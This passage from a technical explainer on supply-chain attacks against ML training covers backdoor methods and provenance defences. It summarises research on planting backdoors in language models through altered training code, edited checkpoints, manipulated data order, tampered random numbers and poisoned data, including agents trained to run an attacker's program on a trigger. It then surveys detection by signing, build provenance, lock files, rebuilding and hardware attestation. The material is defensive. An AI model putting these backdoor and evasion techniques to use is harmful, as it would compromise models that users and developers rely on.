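Li and colleagues tested the attack mainly on a Llama language model with 3 billion weights. They added artificial secrets to the fine-tuning data, amounting to about 0.37% of the tokens, and later recovered 98.4% to 100% of the secrets exactly, depending on the task. The model's scores on its intended task fell by 1.0 to 2.9% of their value. From three other models with 7 or 8 billion weights, they recovered at least 98.8% of the secrets. In one test without the repetition in step 3, the recovery rate fell from 99.75% to zero.

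The altered code made training take 13.8% longer and use 0.55% more memory. Four code-scanning tools raised no alert. Two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, reviewed the code 30 times in total and never identified the backdoor. They described the code as unusual engineering or data maintenance.

The malicious lines remain in the source, so someone who traces what it does with the training data might recognise them. Li and colleagues also expect the attack to leave signs in the computation graph and in how much the weights change in each layer. The attack normally changes only the later layers, to limit the damage to the model's ordinary performance. A team could look for this pattern by comparing checkpoints from before and after the exposure, although fine-tuning without the attack also changes some layers more than others. All these results come from fine-tuning, so they don't show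 how well the method would work over a long pretraining run.

An attacker could add the same extra gradient later in the step, either in the optimizer or in the library that carries gradients between GPUs. The loss function and the model code would look normal. The change in the weights would not match the gradients PyTorch computed, but a team could detect the mismatch only if it had saved those gradients or could replay the step. None of these studies tested such an attack, but the update would be the same as in Li and colleagues' method.

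### Editing the saved checkpoint

An attacker can also let training run correctly and change the file it produces. The save function receives the final weights, and an altered save function can write different ones to storage. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz cite earlier attacks on checkpoints, and Li and colleagues cite BadEdit, a method that backdoors language models by editing their weights. Malicious code could also fine-tune a copy of the weights and save that instead, although this would need more time and memory.

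An altered save function can change a checkpoint without touching any training step. If it alters only the checkpoint at step 15,000, training continues from the correct weights still in memory, and the checkpoint at step 16,000 is sound. The altered file may then stand out because its weights don't fit between those of the checkpoints before and after it. But if the run crashes and resumes from the altered file, every later checkpoint inherits the change.

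An attacker who wants to reach the users of the finished model has to alter only the last saved file, and there is no later file to compare it with. A digest that the team calculates from this file won't reveal the change, because the file was altered before the digest was calculated.

### Choosing the order of the examples

The other places to intervene are earlier in the training step, before the model receives its data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) controlled only which examples the model received and when, without changing the examples themselves.

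The order affects the final weights. Over one pass through $N$ batches, they end up at approximately

$$\theta_{N+1} \approx \theta_1 - \eta \sum_{j} \nabla \ell_j(\theta_1) + \eta^2 \sum_{j} \sum_{k<j} \nabla\nabla \ell_j(\theta_1)\, \nabla \ell_k(\theta_1),$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on batch $j$. The first sum contains every batch once and has the same value in any order. The second depends on which batches came before which, because each batch changes the weights at which the later gradients apply.

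Shumailov and colleagues made models less accurate by presenting the training data in a harmful order. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, rearranging whole batches lowered a model's best test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, and rearranging individual pictures lowered it to 31% or less. On a set of news articles, rearranging whole batches had almost no effect. A team would notice the larger losses in an ordinary benchmark.

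For a backdoor, they chose genuine examples that had the same effect on the weights as poisoned ones. The attack calculates the gradient that a poisoned batch $\hat{X}$ would give and looks for a batch $X$ from the real dataset with nearly the same gradient:

$$\min_{X} \left\| \nabla \ell(\hat{X}, \theta) - \nabla \ell(X, \theta) \right\|.$$

An exact search would take far too long, but trying random selections of examples worked well enough for the model to learn the hidden behaviour over a few batches. The trigger worked 91% of the time on average (±13 percentage points) when the attacker could use the model itself to choose the examples, as malicious code in a training container normally could. With only a smaller stand-in model, it worked 68% of the time (±19 points). An ordinary attack with altered pictures reached 99%.

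Checking the digest of every example would not reveal this attack, because the pictures and labels are all genuine. To detect it, a team would need software that the attacker could not alter to record which examples were in each batch, and would then compare that record with the order the training script should have produced. Someone who can run code in the container has easier ways to plant a backdoor, so this attack matters most if only the data-loading or storage software was compromised, or if the team checks its examples during training.

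### Tampering with random numbers

A random number generator usually determines the order of the examples, along with the initial weights and the random changes made to training pictures. Many models also use it for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) describes how an attacker could tamper with all of these through a compromised library. The likely aims it considers are worse performance and weaker privacy or fairness, not backdoors.

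An attacker who controls the shuffling could in principle choose an order that plants a backdoor, but the altered generator would also need information about the data. The initial weights matter only at the start, so the rebuilt image in the invented run could not have affected them, because it took over at step 12,000.

Bad random numbers can also invalidate a safety test. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times to certify that small changes won't alter the model's answer. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, built a random number generator that passed the randomness tests suggested by NIST, the American standards institute, but made these certificates wrong by a factor of up to 81. *DiffusionHijack* (2026) describes an attack through the generator that an image-making model uses when it runs, so inspecting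 the weights would not reveal the attack.

Statistical tests are therefore a poor way to show that a suspect generator is clean. If the script set a seed (the starting value from which a generator calculates its numbers), the team can run a clean copy of the same version with that seed and compare the two sequences.

### Altering the examples and how many it takes

A compromised data loader can replace some examples after reading them from storage. The stored dataset doesn't change, so its digest still matches. Unless the team saved the batches, the altered examples are gone when the training step ends, and the code in the container image may be the only evidence.

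Data poisoning research gives some idea of how many examples an attacker would have to alter. In these experiments, the researchers put the poisoned text into the dataset and the training software was clean, so the numbers apply to a compromised container image only by inference. This inference is fairly safe, because the weight update depends on what is in a batch, not on how it got there.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models got proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the text and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger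 and several hundred random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The effect was about the same at 13 billion weights as at 600 million, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. They conclude that the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

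Another of their experiments is closer to a training run whose container image changes halfway. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, and resumed its training for 100 or 300 steps with some poisoned examples, so that it would switch from English to German after the trigger. The backdoor worked almost every time with several mixtures of clean and poisoned data. They then trained on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, which weakened the backdoor slowly and by varying amounts. Putting more poisoned examples into each batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

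Producing gibberish and changing language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether they would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a harder behaviour, making an agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer) download and run a program from the attacker's address whenever the trigger appeared. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into agents using only clean data.

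The experiments tested two triggers. One was an odd string of ten punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on some companies' machines. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

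| Model size (weights) | File path as trigger | Odd string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These results come from poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a software change. Sample conversations demonstrating the behaviour were much less effective, reaching 3.2% for the file path at the largest size. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and their benchmark scores after pretraining were within a point of the clean models' scores.

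The attack became much weaker with less poison. Hu and colleagues tested lower amounts on the largest model with the odd string as the trigger, training one model at each level. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the agent issued the command at least once on 1.4% of the prompts. With twenty times as many, the figure was 0.8%, which they attribute to chance variation between single runs. At that ratio, the 0.1% level is roughly 500,000 documents. The figure of 250 is therefore not a general threshold, and nobody has established how many examples other behaviours would need.

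In the invented run, 250 poisoned examples spread over the 8,000 exposed steps would come to one every 32 steps. An attacker who controlled the data loader would have no reason to use so few. People who plant poisoned text on the web can't choose when a model will train on it, and they have to get it past the filters developers use to clean their data. A compromised loader adds its examples after the filtering and could put one in every batch, for a total of 8,000.

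## Checking how the image was built

Nearly all of these attacks need altered software inside the training container. If a team can show that an image contained only the intended software, the training steps that used it are much less suspect. The team may have to do this for many images if a build machine ran a compromised tool such as Trivy.

The team can start with the quickest check, which is to compare the image's digest with the one it approved and verify the image's signature. It then reads the provenance record, which describes the inputs, instructions and machine that produced the image. Next it compares the installed packages with a lock file, a list of the exact version and hash of each package the image should contain. The last check, rebuilding the image elsewhere, takes the most work. The table shows how each check performs against four attacks. The attacker may move a tag to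 another image, publish a malicious version of a package that the image installs, steal the team's signing identity, or take over the build machine.

| Check | Moved tag | Malicious dependency | Stolen signing identity | Compromised build machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare digests | Catches it | Misses it if the approved image already had the dependency | Catches a new image | Misses it if the team approved the machine's output |
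| Verify the signature | Catches an unsigned image, but not another image the team signed | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, because the output gets the usual signature |
| Read the provenance record | Catches an image from the wrong source or builder | Catches it only if the record lists the package | Misses it if the attacker can produce a matching record | Usually misses it |
| Compare packages with the lock file | Catches it if the packages differ | Catches it if the lock file is older than the malicious release | Catches it if the packages differ | Misses changes outside the listed packages |
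| Rebuild elsewhere | Catches it if the contents differ | Misses it if the rebuild installs the same package | Catches contents that the source doesn't produce | Catches it unless the rebuild uses the same corrupted tool |

### Comparing digests

The team needs to compare the digest of the image that ran, which is in the job logs, with the digest of the image that somebody approved. In the invented run, the team had approved the original image, but the job that restarted after step 12,000 used an image with a different digest, so the comparison would have exposed the change. It would not have shown that the change was malicious, because a colleague's harmless rebuild also produces a new digest. The digests may also differ only because one of them is the digest of the image's index rather than of the image itself.

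Checking that an image's digest matches the approved one helps only if the approved image was trustworthy. Many teams approve an image by running a few tests and copying the digest that the build machine reports. If an attacker controlled that machine, the team approved the attacker's image, and every later comparison will succeed. The team also has to store the approved digest where neither the build machine nor the training job can change it.

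### Verifying the signature

To sign an image, the signer uses a private key to calculate a value from the image's digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check that value. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly these contents, which may still be malicious.

A long-lived private key is a risk because anyone who steals it can keep signing images until someone notices. Sigstore, a free signing service that many open-source projects use, avoids such keys. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) describes how it works. The signer, often an automated build job, proves its identity through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard login protocol. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties this identity to a new key. The signer uses the key to sign the image, and a public log called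 Rekor records the signature. Nobody can remove an entry from the log without being detected, so people can still check the signature long after the certificate has expired.

Anyone with an ordinary online account can get a Sigstore certificate, so a valid signature on an image isn't enough. The team also has to specify which repository and build job should have signed it. In an investigation, the team can search the log for signatures under its own identity that it did not make.

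Sigstore's log records who signed an image but not which registry supplied it. McCann points out that the same file has the same signature in two registries. An attacker who can move a tag could therefore point it at an old image that the team signed before learning of a security hole in it, and the signature would still be valid.

A malicious image can have a correct signature without any theft or forgery. In the invented example, the colleague's rebuild went through the team's normal build service, which installed the malicious library and signed the result as usual. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes a similar case at the software company SolarWinds, where attackers compromised the system that built the company's Orion product. The malicious updates carried trusted signatures, and roughly 18,000 organisations downloaded them.

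### Reading the provenance record

A provenance record usually comes as an attestation, a signed statement about how a file was produced. Many tools use the format of in-toto, a framework for checking the steps of a software build. Each statement names one or more files by digest, gives the type of claim, and then makes the claim. For builds, the most common type comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for secure building. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, lists its contents as the subject, builder, build definition, parameters and dependencies. A simplified record for the team's rebuilt image might contain the following, with "batchfeed" as an invented name for the malicious library:

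| Field | Recorded value | What the team compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Image "train-base", digest 7be1… | The digest that ran |
| Builder | The team's hosted build service | The builder it normally uses |
| Build definition | Job "build-image" in the repository "train-images", commit 4c09… | The last commit somebody reviewed |
| Parameters | Branch "main" | Its normal settings |
| Dependencies | Base image, digest a52f…; batchfeed 3.4.1, hash 91d0… | The lock file |

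All of this is true, and the first four rows look normal. Only the last row would help the team, because its lock file specifies batchfeed 3.4.0. A real record may not have that row, because builders often record the source commit and the base image but not every package that pip downloaded. Even SLSA's highest build level doesn't require a complete list.

How far to trust a record depends on what could have interfered with it. SLSA's *Build*, part of the current version 1.2 of the specification, defines four levels:

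- **L0** has no requirements.
- **L1** requires a provenance record, which may be unsigned and is trivial to forge. It helps to find mistakes, such as a build from the wrong commit.
- **L2** requires a hosted build platform that generates and signs the record itself. This protects against changes after the build, but an attacker inside the build may still be able to forge the record easily.
- **L3** requires the platform to stop builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing secret out of reach of the build's own steps. Forging a record then means exploiting a flaw in the platform, which SLSA considers beyond most attackers.

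Older texts mention a level 4, which came from an earlier version. Even L3 relies on a trustworthy platform. An attacker who controls the platform, as at SolarWinds, can alter the image and sign a normal-looking record for it.

SLSA's build record covers one build. If the work takes several steps, a project can use an in-toto layout, which lists the expected steps and who may carry out each one. Suppose one machine compiles a library and another copies it into the image. Each signs the digests of the files it received and produced. If an attacker swaps the library between them, the second machine's input won't match the first machine's output, and the image fails the check. The check won't catch a compromised first machine that alters the library before calculating its digest.

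*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) makes the general point that a valid signature on a statement does not show that the statement is true or that it includes every relevant fact. The signed format also does not stop someone from deleting a statement. A missing statement should therefore count as a failed check, at least for images whose builder normally produces one.

### Valid provenance on malicious packages

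Several attacks in 2026 produced malicious packages with valid provenance. The best documented was on TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the security advisory, and SLSA (2026) agree on how it worked:

1. TanStack's repository automatically ran a job on changes proposed by outsiders, with the repository's own permissions. The attacker proposed a change that contained malicious code.
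2. The code put altered packages into a cache that the project's release job also used.
3. When the release job ran, it loaded the altered packages. Their code searched the build machine's memory and found the OIDC token that identified the job to other services.
4. The attacker used the token to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in about six minutes, with valid attestations.

The attacker did not change the release job's instructions. The attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, its release job and its main branch, so a check for the expected builder would have passed.

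SLSA says that the provenance built into npm, the JavaScript package registry, reaches only Build Level 2 (L2). Kurmi (2026), of the security company StepSecurity, described the attestations as L3, and The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) repeated this. SLSA has an interest in defending its own specification, but it is right, because L3 forbids one build from poisoning another's cache and forbids build steps from reaching the signing identity, and the attack did both. An attestation doesn't prove its own level, so a team has to find out how well its builder separates jobs. On GitHub, projects can reach L3 by using a shared build job that individual developers can't edit, but they then have to trust whoever controls it.

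One sign of the attack was that both release jobs failed, yet packages appeared while they were running. Standard SLSA tools don't check for this, but a team can look up the job named in an image's record and see whether it finished normally.

In other attacks, the build system worked correctly on malicious source code. On 4 August, an attacker took over the account of the maintainer of keyv, a widely used caching library, added malicious code to its repository and released it through the project's normal build. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), the entry for this release, notes that "provenance attests build integrity, not source integrity". A similar attack on 9 September compromised a smaller package, dforge-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the attacker changed three lines so that any change to the main branch would start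 a release. The attestation is still in Sigstore's log and identifies the attacker's commit. Anyone who had compared that commit with the last one the project reviewed would have had a reason not to use the release.

Red Hat, a large supplier of Linux software, lost control of a GitHub account in late May. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms that the attacker used the account to add malicious code to the company's packages. In *Mini Shai-Hulud "Miasma"* (2026), the security company SafeDep counted 64 malicious versions, all with valid provenance. SafeDep blames an npm rule that checks the repository and the release job's filename but not the branch. A team can be stricter than npm by also requiring a particular branch.

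SLSA 1.2 also has a Source Track, for attestations about who wrote and reviewed a change. These attestations could help against a stolen account if the project requires a second person's approval and the thief can't turn that requirement off.

Checking provenance can expose some malicious uploads made with stolen credentials. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance*, a post on a personal blog, describes malicious versions of the JavaScript library Axios that an attacker uploaded by hand with a stolen token. These versions lacked the provenance that Axios's legitimate releases had.

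All of these were JavaScript packages, which a training image may not contain. However, The Hacker News also links the TanStack campaign to malicious packages from Mistral AI and Guardrails AI. The same build services produce and sign container images, so a malicious image could have equally valid provenance.

### Comparing packages with the lock file

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. A team can compare an image's SBOM with its lock file to find packages that are missing, unexpected or at the wrong version. For the rebuilt image, this comparison would show batchfeed 3.4.1 where the lock file has 3.4.0.

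The comparison works only if the lock file is older than the malicious release. Some teams let a program update the lock file automatically, and if it ran on the day of the attack, the lock file would also specify 3.4.1. The team should look in the file's history for a version from before the attack and check which packages have changed since.

Version numbers alone are weak evidence, since an attacker can change a package's files without changing its version number. Many lock files also contain the hash of each package as the server supplied it. The team can download the package again on a clean machine, check it against that hash, unpack it, and compare its files with those in the image. This comparison also catches files that a build machine altered after installation.

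SBOM tools can miss components that were present only during the build. The malicious TanStack packages listed a dependency called "@tanstack/setup", which ran the attacker's code and then deliberately failed to install. According to OSV's advisory, npm discards such a package without leaving a trace among the installed packages. An SBOM made from the finished image would therefore list the infected TanStack package but not the extra dependency that started the attack. It would also miss a file that belongs to no package, such as a script that a compromised build machine added.

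The team should generate the SBOM itself, on a machine the suspected attacker did not reach. Trivy, the scanner that attackers compromised in March, is also a common tool for making SBOMs, and a compromised tool can leave out whatever the attacker wants to hide.

### Rebuilding the image elsewhere

If a build is reproducible, anyone who uses the same source, tools and settings gets exactly the same file. A team can then have the image rebuilt on separate machines and compare the digests. SLSA recommends this because the other machines don't share the original build's cache or any other local source of corruption. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would have differed from the malicious versions.

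The rebuild has to start from inputs that the team has reason to trust. If it installed batchfeed 3.4.1 again, the two images could match and both be malicious. Rebuilding also doesn't remove malicious source code. In the attack on XZ, a compression library in most Linux systems, a contributor who had gained the maintainers' trust hid the payload in test files and changed the build scripts to include it. A second build from the same release would have contained the same backdoor.

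Even clean source code is not enough if the compiler is corrupt. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a processor runs. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how to hide an attack there in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

1. He changed a compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that he knew.
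2. He added a second change, which made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself.
3. He compiled this source once to get a corrupt compiler, then restored the original source.

From then on, the corrupt compiler turned its own clean source into another corrupt compiler. Someone reading the source of the compiler or the login program would find nothing wrong. Two people who compiled the login program with the corrupt compiler on separate machines could get identical binaries and wrongly take the match as evidence that the program was clean.

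David A. Wheeler found a way to detect this attack, which he published in 2005 and developed in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. In the simplest case, a compiler $A$ has supposedly compiled itself from source $s$. The tester needs a second compiler $T$ and calculates

$$B_1 = T(s), \qquad B_2 = B_1(s).$$

$T$ compiles $s$, the source of the suspect compiler $A$, to give $B_1$, which compiles $s$ again to give $B_2$. $A$ and $B_1$ contain different machine code because different compilers translated them. But if both follow $s$ faithfully, they produce the same output when they compile $s$, so $B_2$ should match $A$ bit for bit. If Thompson's changes are in $A$ and not in $T$, they will be missing from $B_2$, and the two files will differ.

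$T$ only has to compile $s$ correctly and not contain a matching attack. It can otherwise be a poor compiler, or even contain other malicious code. The compilation also has to give the same output every time. Wheeler proved that the method works under these assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large, widely used C compiler. The method shows that a compiler matches its source, but someone still has to check the source itself for malicious code.

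The rebuild of a training image shouldn't reuse the tools under suspicion. Starting from the same base image reuses its compiler, Python and pip. Building the whole image with a different compiler makes a direct comparison useless, because even uncompromised compilers produce different machine code from the same source. A separately obtained copy of the same compiler version is better, ideally one that has passed Wheeler's test.

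### Why GPU images are hard to reproduce

Few teams will get a bit-for-bit match for a large training image. Many of the obstacles are ordinary:

- Layers contain the date and time of each file, so an identical build a day later can have a different digest. Docker's builder can set these dates to a fixed value, but the team has to request it.
- If a package server has since removed a version, the team needs a saved copy to repeat the build.
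- Some compiled files contain the folder in which the build ran, or instructions chosen for the build machine's processor.
- Compiling PyTorch for several kinds of GPU can take hours, so most teams install a ready-made version and have never compiled it themselves.

A team cannot rebuild some parts of the image from source. NVIDIA publishes its arithmetic libraries cuBLAS and cuDNN only as compiled files, so a team can check that its copy is the one NVIDIA distributes, but not what that copy does. A team could compile NCCL and Transformer Engine itself, because NVIDIA publishes their source.

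The team can save much of this work by checking the image's layers separately. If the image starts from NVIDIA's, its lowest layers should have exactly the digests that NVIDIA's registry gives for that version. If they match, the team has to rebuild only its own layers. It should also compare the files in the complete image, because an upper layer can replace a file from a lower one.

When the digests of the rebuilt layers differ, a file-by-file comparison may still explain why. In the invented example, suppose the team rebuilds its image with batchfeed 3.4.0 and finds 4,000 files with different dates but the same contents, 12 compiled files that differ only in a folder name, and 3 changed files in batchfeed. The team would then search those three files for code that could have altered the training. If it had instead found an unexplained difference in a compiled PyTorch library, it would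 have to treat the image as compromised until someone could explain the difference.

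## Linking the weights to the run that produced them

A clean image gives the team little reason to trust a set of weights until the team can show that the weights came from that image. In the invented run, proving that the image from before the crash contained only the intended software would not make the final weights less suspect, because a different image ran from step 12,001. The proof also wouldn't help if someone had swapped the weights file in storage after the run.

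Google (2023) described training as a kind of build and argued that signatures and provenance could protect models as they protect other software. To protect a model this way, the team needs a record of the training run as well as of the container image.

### What a training record has to link

A useful record is a single signed statement containing the digests of all the run's inputs and of the weights it produced. The table shows what the team's record for steps 12,001 to 20,000 might contain. For each entry, the last column shows what an attacker could replace without contradicting the record if it were missing that entry.

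| Entry | Recorded value | What an attacker could replace |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Digest 7be1… | The image behind the tag "latest" |
| Training code | Commit e27a… | The script, for example with an altered loss |
| Data | Digest of each file | The dataset, with a poisoned copy |
| Configuration | Start-up command, learning rate, random seed | The start-up command, so that it installs another package |
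| Starting checkpoint | Step 12,000, digest 88ab… | The checkpoint, with one that already has a backdoor |
| Output | Step 20,000, digest f60c… | The finished weights, with those of another run |

One entry missing from the record is enough to allow an attack. Suppose the record doesn't identify the checkpoint the job started from, and an attacker with a stolen storage key has put a backdoor into that checkpoint, which was saved at step 12,000. The job resumes from it in a clean image, with reviewed code and genuine data. Every entry in the record is true and the final weights match their digest, but the weights may still contain the backdoor.

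The run needs two records, one for each image. The output digest in the first should equal the starting digest in the second, and a swapped checkpoint would break that match.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a similar record in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*. It covers the data, the code, the software environment with its image digest, the training settings, the type of processor and driver, and details of the run such as its start and end times and output digests. They put these claims into in-toto statements, sign them through Sigstore and tie them to the digest of the weights, so that nobody can attach them to another file. Their list omits the starting checkpoint, which the record of a resumed or fine-tuned run needs to include.

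Even a complete record covers only files, so it would still look normal after an attack through the data loader or the save function. If the program that writes the record runs inside the training container, a malicious library can also make it write false entries. To show that the calculations were right, the team needs to repeat them or have a proof that each training step was computed correctly.

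### Signing the weights

Most organisations that attach any signed statement to their models use something much simpler than a training record. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, supports a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format. The signing program does three things:

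1. It calculates a digest of each file in the model's folder, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest.
3. It signs the whole manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.

The signer can use Sigstore, a company certificate or an ordinary private key. To verify the model, a user checks the signature, recalculates the digests and compares them with the manifest.

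The signature doesn't show which image, code or data produced the model. OMS has an optional section for these details, but it wasn't yet supported when the format came out in June 2025. OpenSSF was then working with the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, on adding the hardware used and the sources of the training data. The documentation for Sigstore's signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), claims only that a user can check that nobody has tampered with the model "after training".

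Anyone who can change the weights file between the end of training and the signing gets a valid signature on the changed file. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends signing during the training process and checking the signature at every later use.

Signing inside the training job closes that gap. Sigstore's tool can do this automatically on several build and cloud services, using the job's identity. But malicious code in the job may be able to use the same identity, as the TanStack attacker did, and sign any weights. It is safer to have a separate service sign each checkpoint as soon as it appears in storage, although this doesn't help if the save function has already altered the weights.

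If the team in the example had signed its checkpoints with Sigstore as it saved them, it could now use the public log to check whether anyone had replaced the file from step 12,000.

Organisations that sign models today mostly do so at publication. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, just before publishing them. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but NVIDIA could not observe Meta's training run. IBM signs its Granite models under an IBM identity and calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, that signs models automatically during upload, so backdoored weights uploaded there would also get a valid signature.

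### Checking the evidence before release

Records and signatures help only if somebody looks at them before using the weights. Tan and colleagues propose a release gate, a program that every model has to pass before it may enter training, fine-tuning or deployment. The gate works in this order:

1. It checks the file format and refuses formats that can run code when a program loads them, such as Python's pickle.
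2. It verifies the signatures and provenance statements, if the model has any.
3. It scans the accompanying packages and files for malicious code.
4. For high-risk models, it can also take in reports from monitoring tools, for example about unexpected network connections while the model loads.

The gate then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for human review, and records the reasons. In Tan and colleagues' worked example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code, and the gate quarantines it. If a trial load on an isolated machine then starts suspicious processes, the gate blocks the checkpoint.

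The team's rules determine whether such a gate would have stopped the weights from the invented run. A rule that requires a signed training record would have let them through, because the record is genuine. Accepting only images from an approved list would have caught the unfamiliar digest 7be1…, unless the build service automatically adds every new image to that list. The team could still search the saved records later for the bad digest and find every model that the image had produced.

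Tan and colleagues have not yet measured how well their gate works, and they accept that scanning can't reliably find a backdoor in weights. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, built and tested a related gate, which checks whether earlier test results still apply to a model about to be released. They tried nine manipulations, such as editing a failed result after it was signed or presenting results for an older dataset. A gate that mainly checked signatures stopped three. The full gate, which also checked who had signed and whether each result belonged to these exact versions of the inputs, stopped eight. The ninth manipulation changed how a fairness test defined its groups, and it got past every gate they tried because the list of the test's inputs did not include that definition.

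They then looked at how often real projects leave inputs off such lists, using 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool that reruns a step only if one of its listed inputs has changed. In 31% of the projects, DVC would at least once have reused an old result even though the code or settings behind it had changed. This happened in 3.3% of all the saved changes they replayed, or 13.2% when they also counted changes to the software environment, such as lock files and Dockerfiles.

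Many of these omissions were harmless, but in a sample of 40 that Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked by hand, 14 had plausibly changed a result. One harmful case came from the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which uses a model to estimate house values for taxation. In January 2024 someone corrected a line in the script that evaluates the model. DVC would have kept the old, wrong statistics, because the project's list didn't include its own scripts until August.

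None of this involved an attacker, but a training record has the same weakness. If somebody writes the list of inputs by hand and leaves out a package that the job installs at start-up, the record can pass every check even if the package changes. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend working out code dependencies automatically and treating the environment as an input, identified by the digest of the image or lock file.

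### Checking files as they reach the GPU

A gate checks a file only once, so someone can replace the file afterwards. Checking it at every use is safer but takes time. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) found that an ordinary processor (CPU) needed up to 26 seconds to hash a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Some clusters load files straight into the GPU's memory, so the CPU never has a copy to check.

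The Sentry system hashes the weights on the GPU. It splits them into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes many blocks at once, and then combines the digests in pairs until one is left. The fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the CPU, with the largest gain for SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the usual choice, Sentry was at most 30 times as fast as the CPU on the same GPU, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The final digest differs from the digest of the weights file, so it is useful only if the publisher also signed a digest calculated in this way.

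Datasets are harder, because training programs shuffle the examples. Sentry therefore uses a hash that doesn't depend on their order:

$$H(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i) \bmod 2^{16},$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the digest of example $i$, divided into 16-bit numbers that Sentry adds separately. It keeps a running total as the batches arrive and compares the total with the signed value after a full pass through the data. With batches of 32, the check took 13% of the data-processing time for a set of small pictures and 5% for a set of texts. On the CPU it took 41% and 76%. These are shares of the time spent preparing data, so the effect on the length of a whole training run could be much smaller.

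This would catch a poisoned copy of a dataset, but only after the model had trained on it for a full pass. Several of the attacks described earlier would get past it:

- The harmful orderings of Shumailov and colleagues give the same total as any other order.
- Sentry hashes each picture before the training program crops or rotates it, so a malicious library can still add a trigger afterwards.
- A malicious library in the container could skip the check or report that it succeeded.

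Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's own software is sound, which excludes the last case. Sentry can show that a file hasn't changed on its way to the GPU, but after an image compromise the team can rely on that result only if Sentry ran from a clean image.

### Keeping the record in protected hardware

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, tried to make training records trustworthy even when the company that runs the machines may be dishonest. Their framework, Atlas, handles each stage of a model's production as follows:

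1. A client program beside the training job hashes every input file and compares the digests with expected values in a log that accepts only additions.
2. The training code runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor shields from the rest of the machine.
3. At the end, the client hashes the outputs and signs a record with a key generated inside that environment.
4. The new record includes the digest of each input's own record, so a checker can follow the chain from the finished model back to the raw data.

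In a chain like this, the swapped checkpoint from step 12,000 would stand out, because no earlier record would list it as an output.

In preliminary tests, training took less than 8% longer with Atlas. The tests were fine-tuning runs on BERT, an older language model, and on a model that ranks search results. Spoczynski and colleagues have not published detailed benchmarks and list support for distributed training as future work, so the 8% may not apply to a large run on many GPUs. They also name GPU attestation as a weak point of current hardware. Atlas protects the data that passes between CPU and GPU, but it can't cover the work on the GPU itself without support from the GPU.

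### What hardware attestation covers

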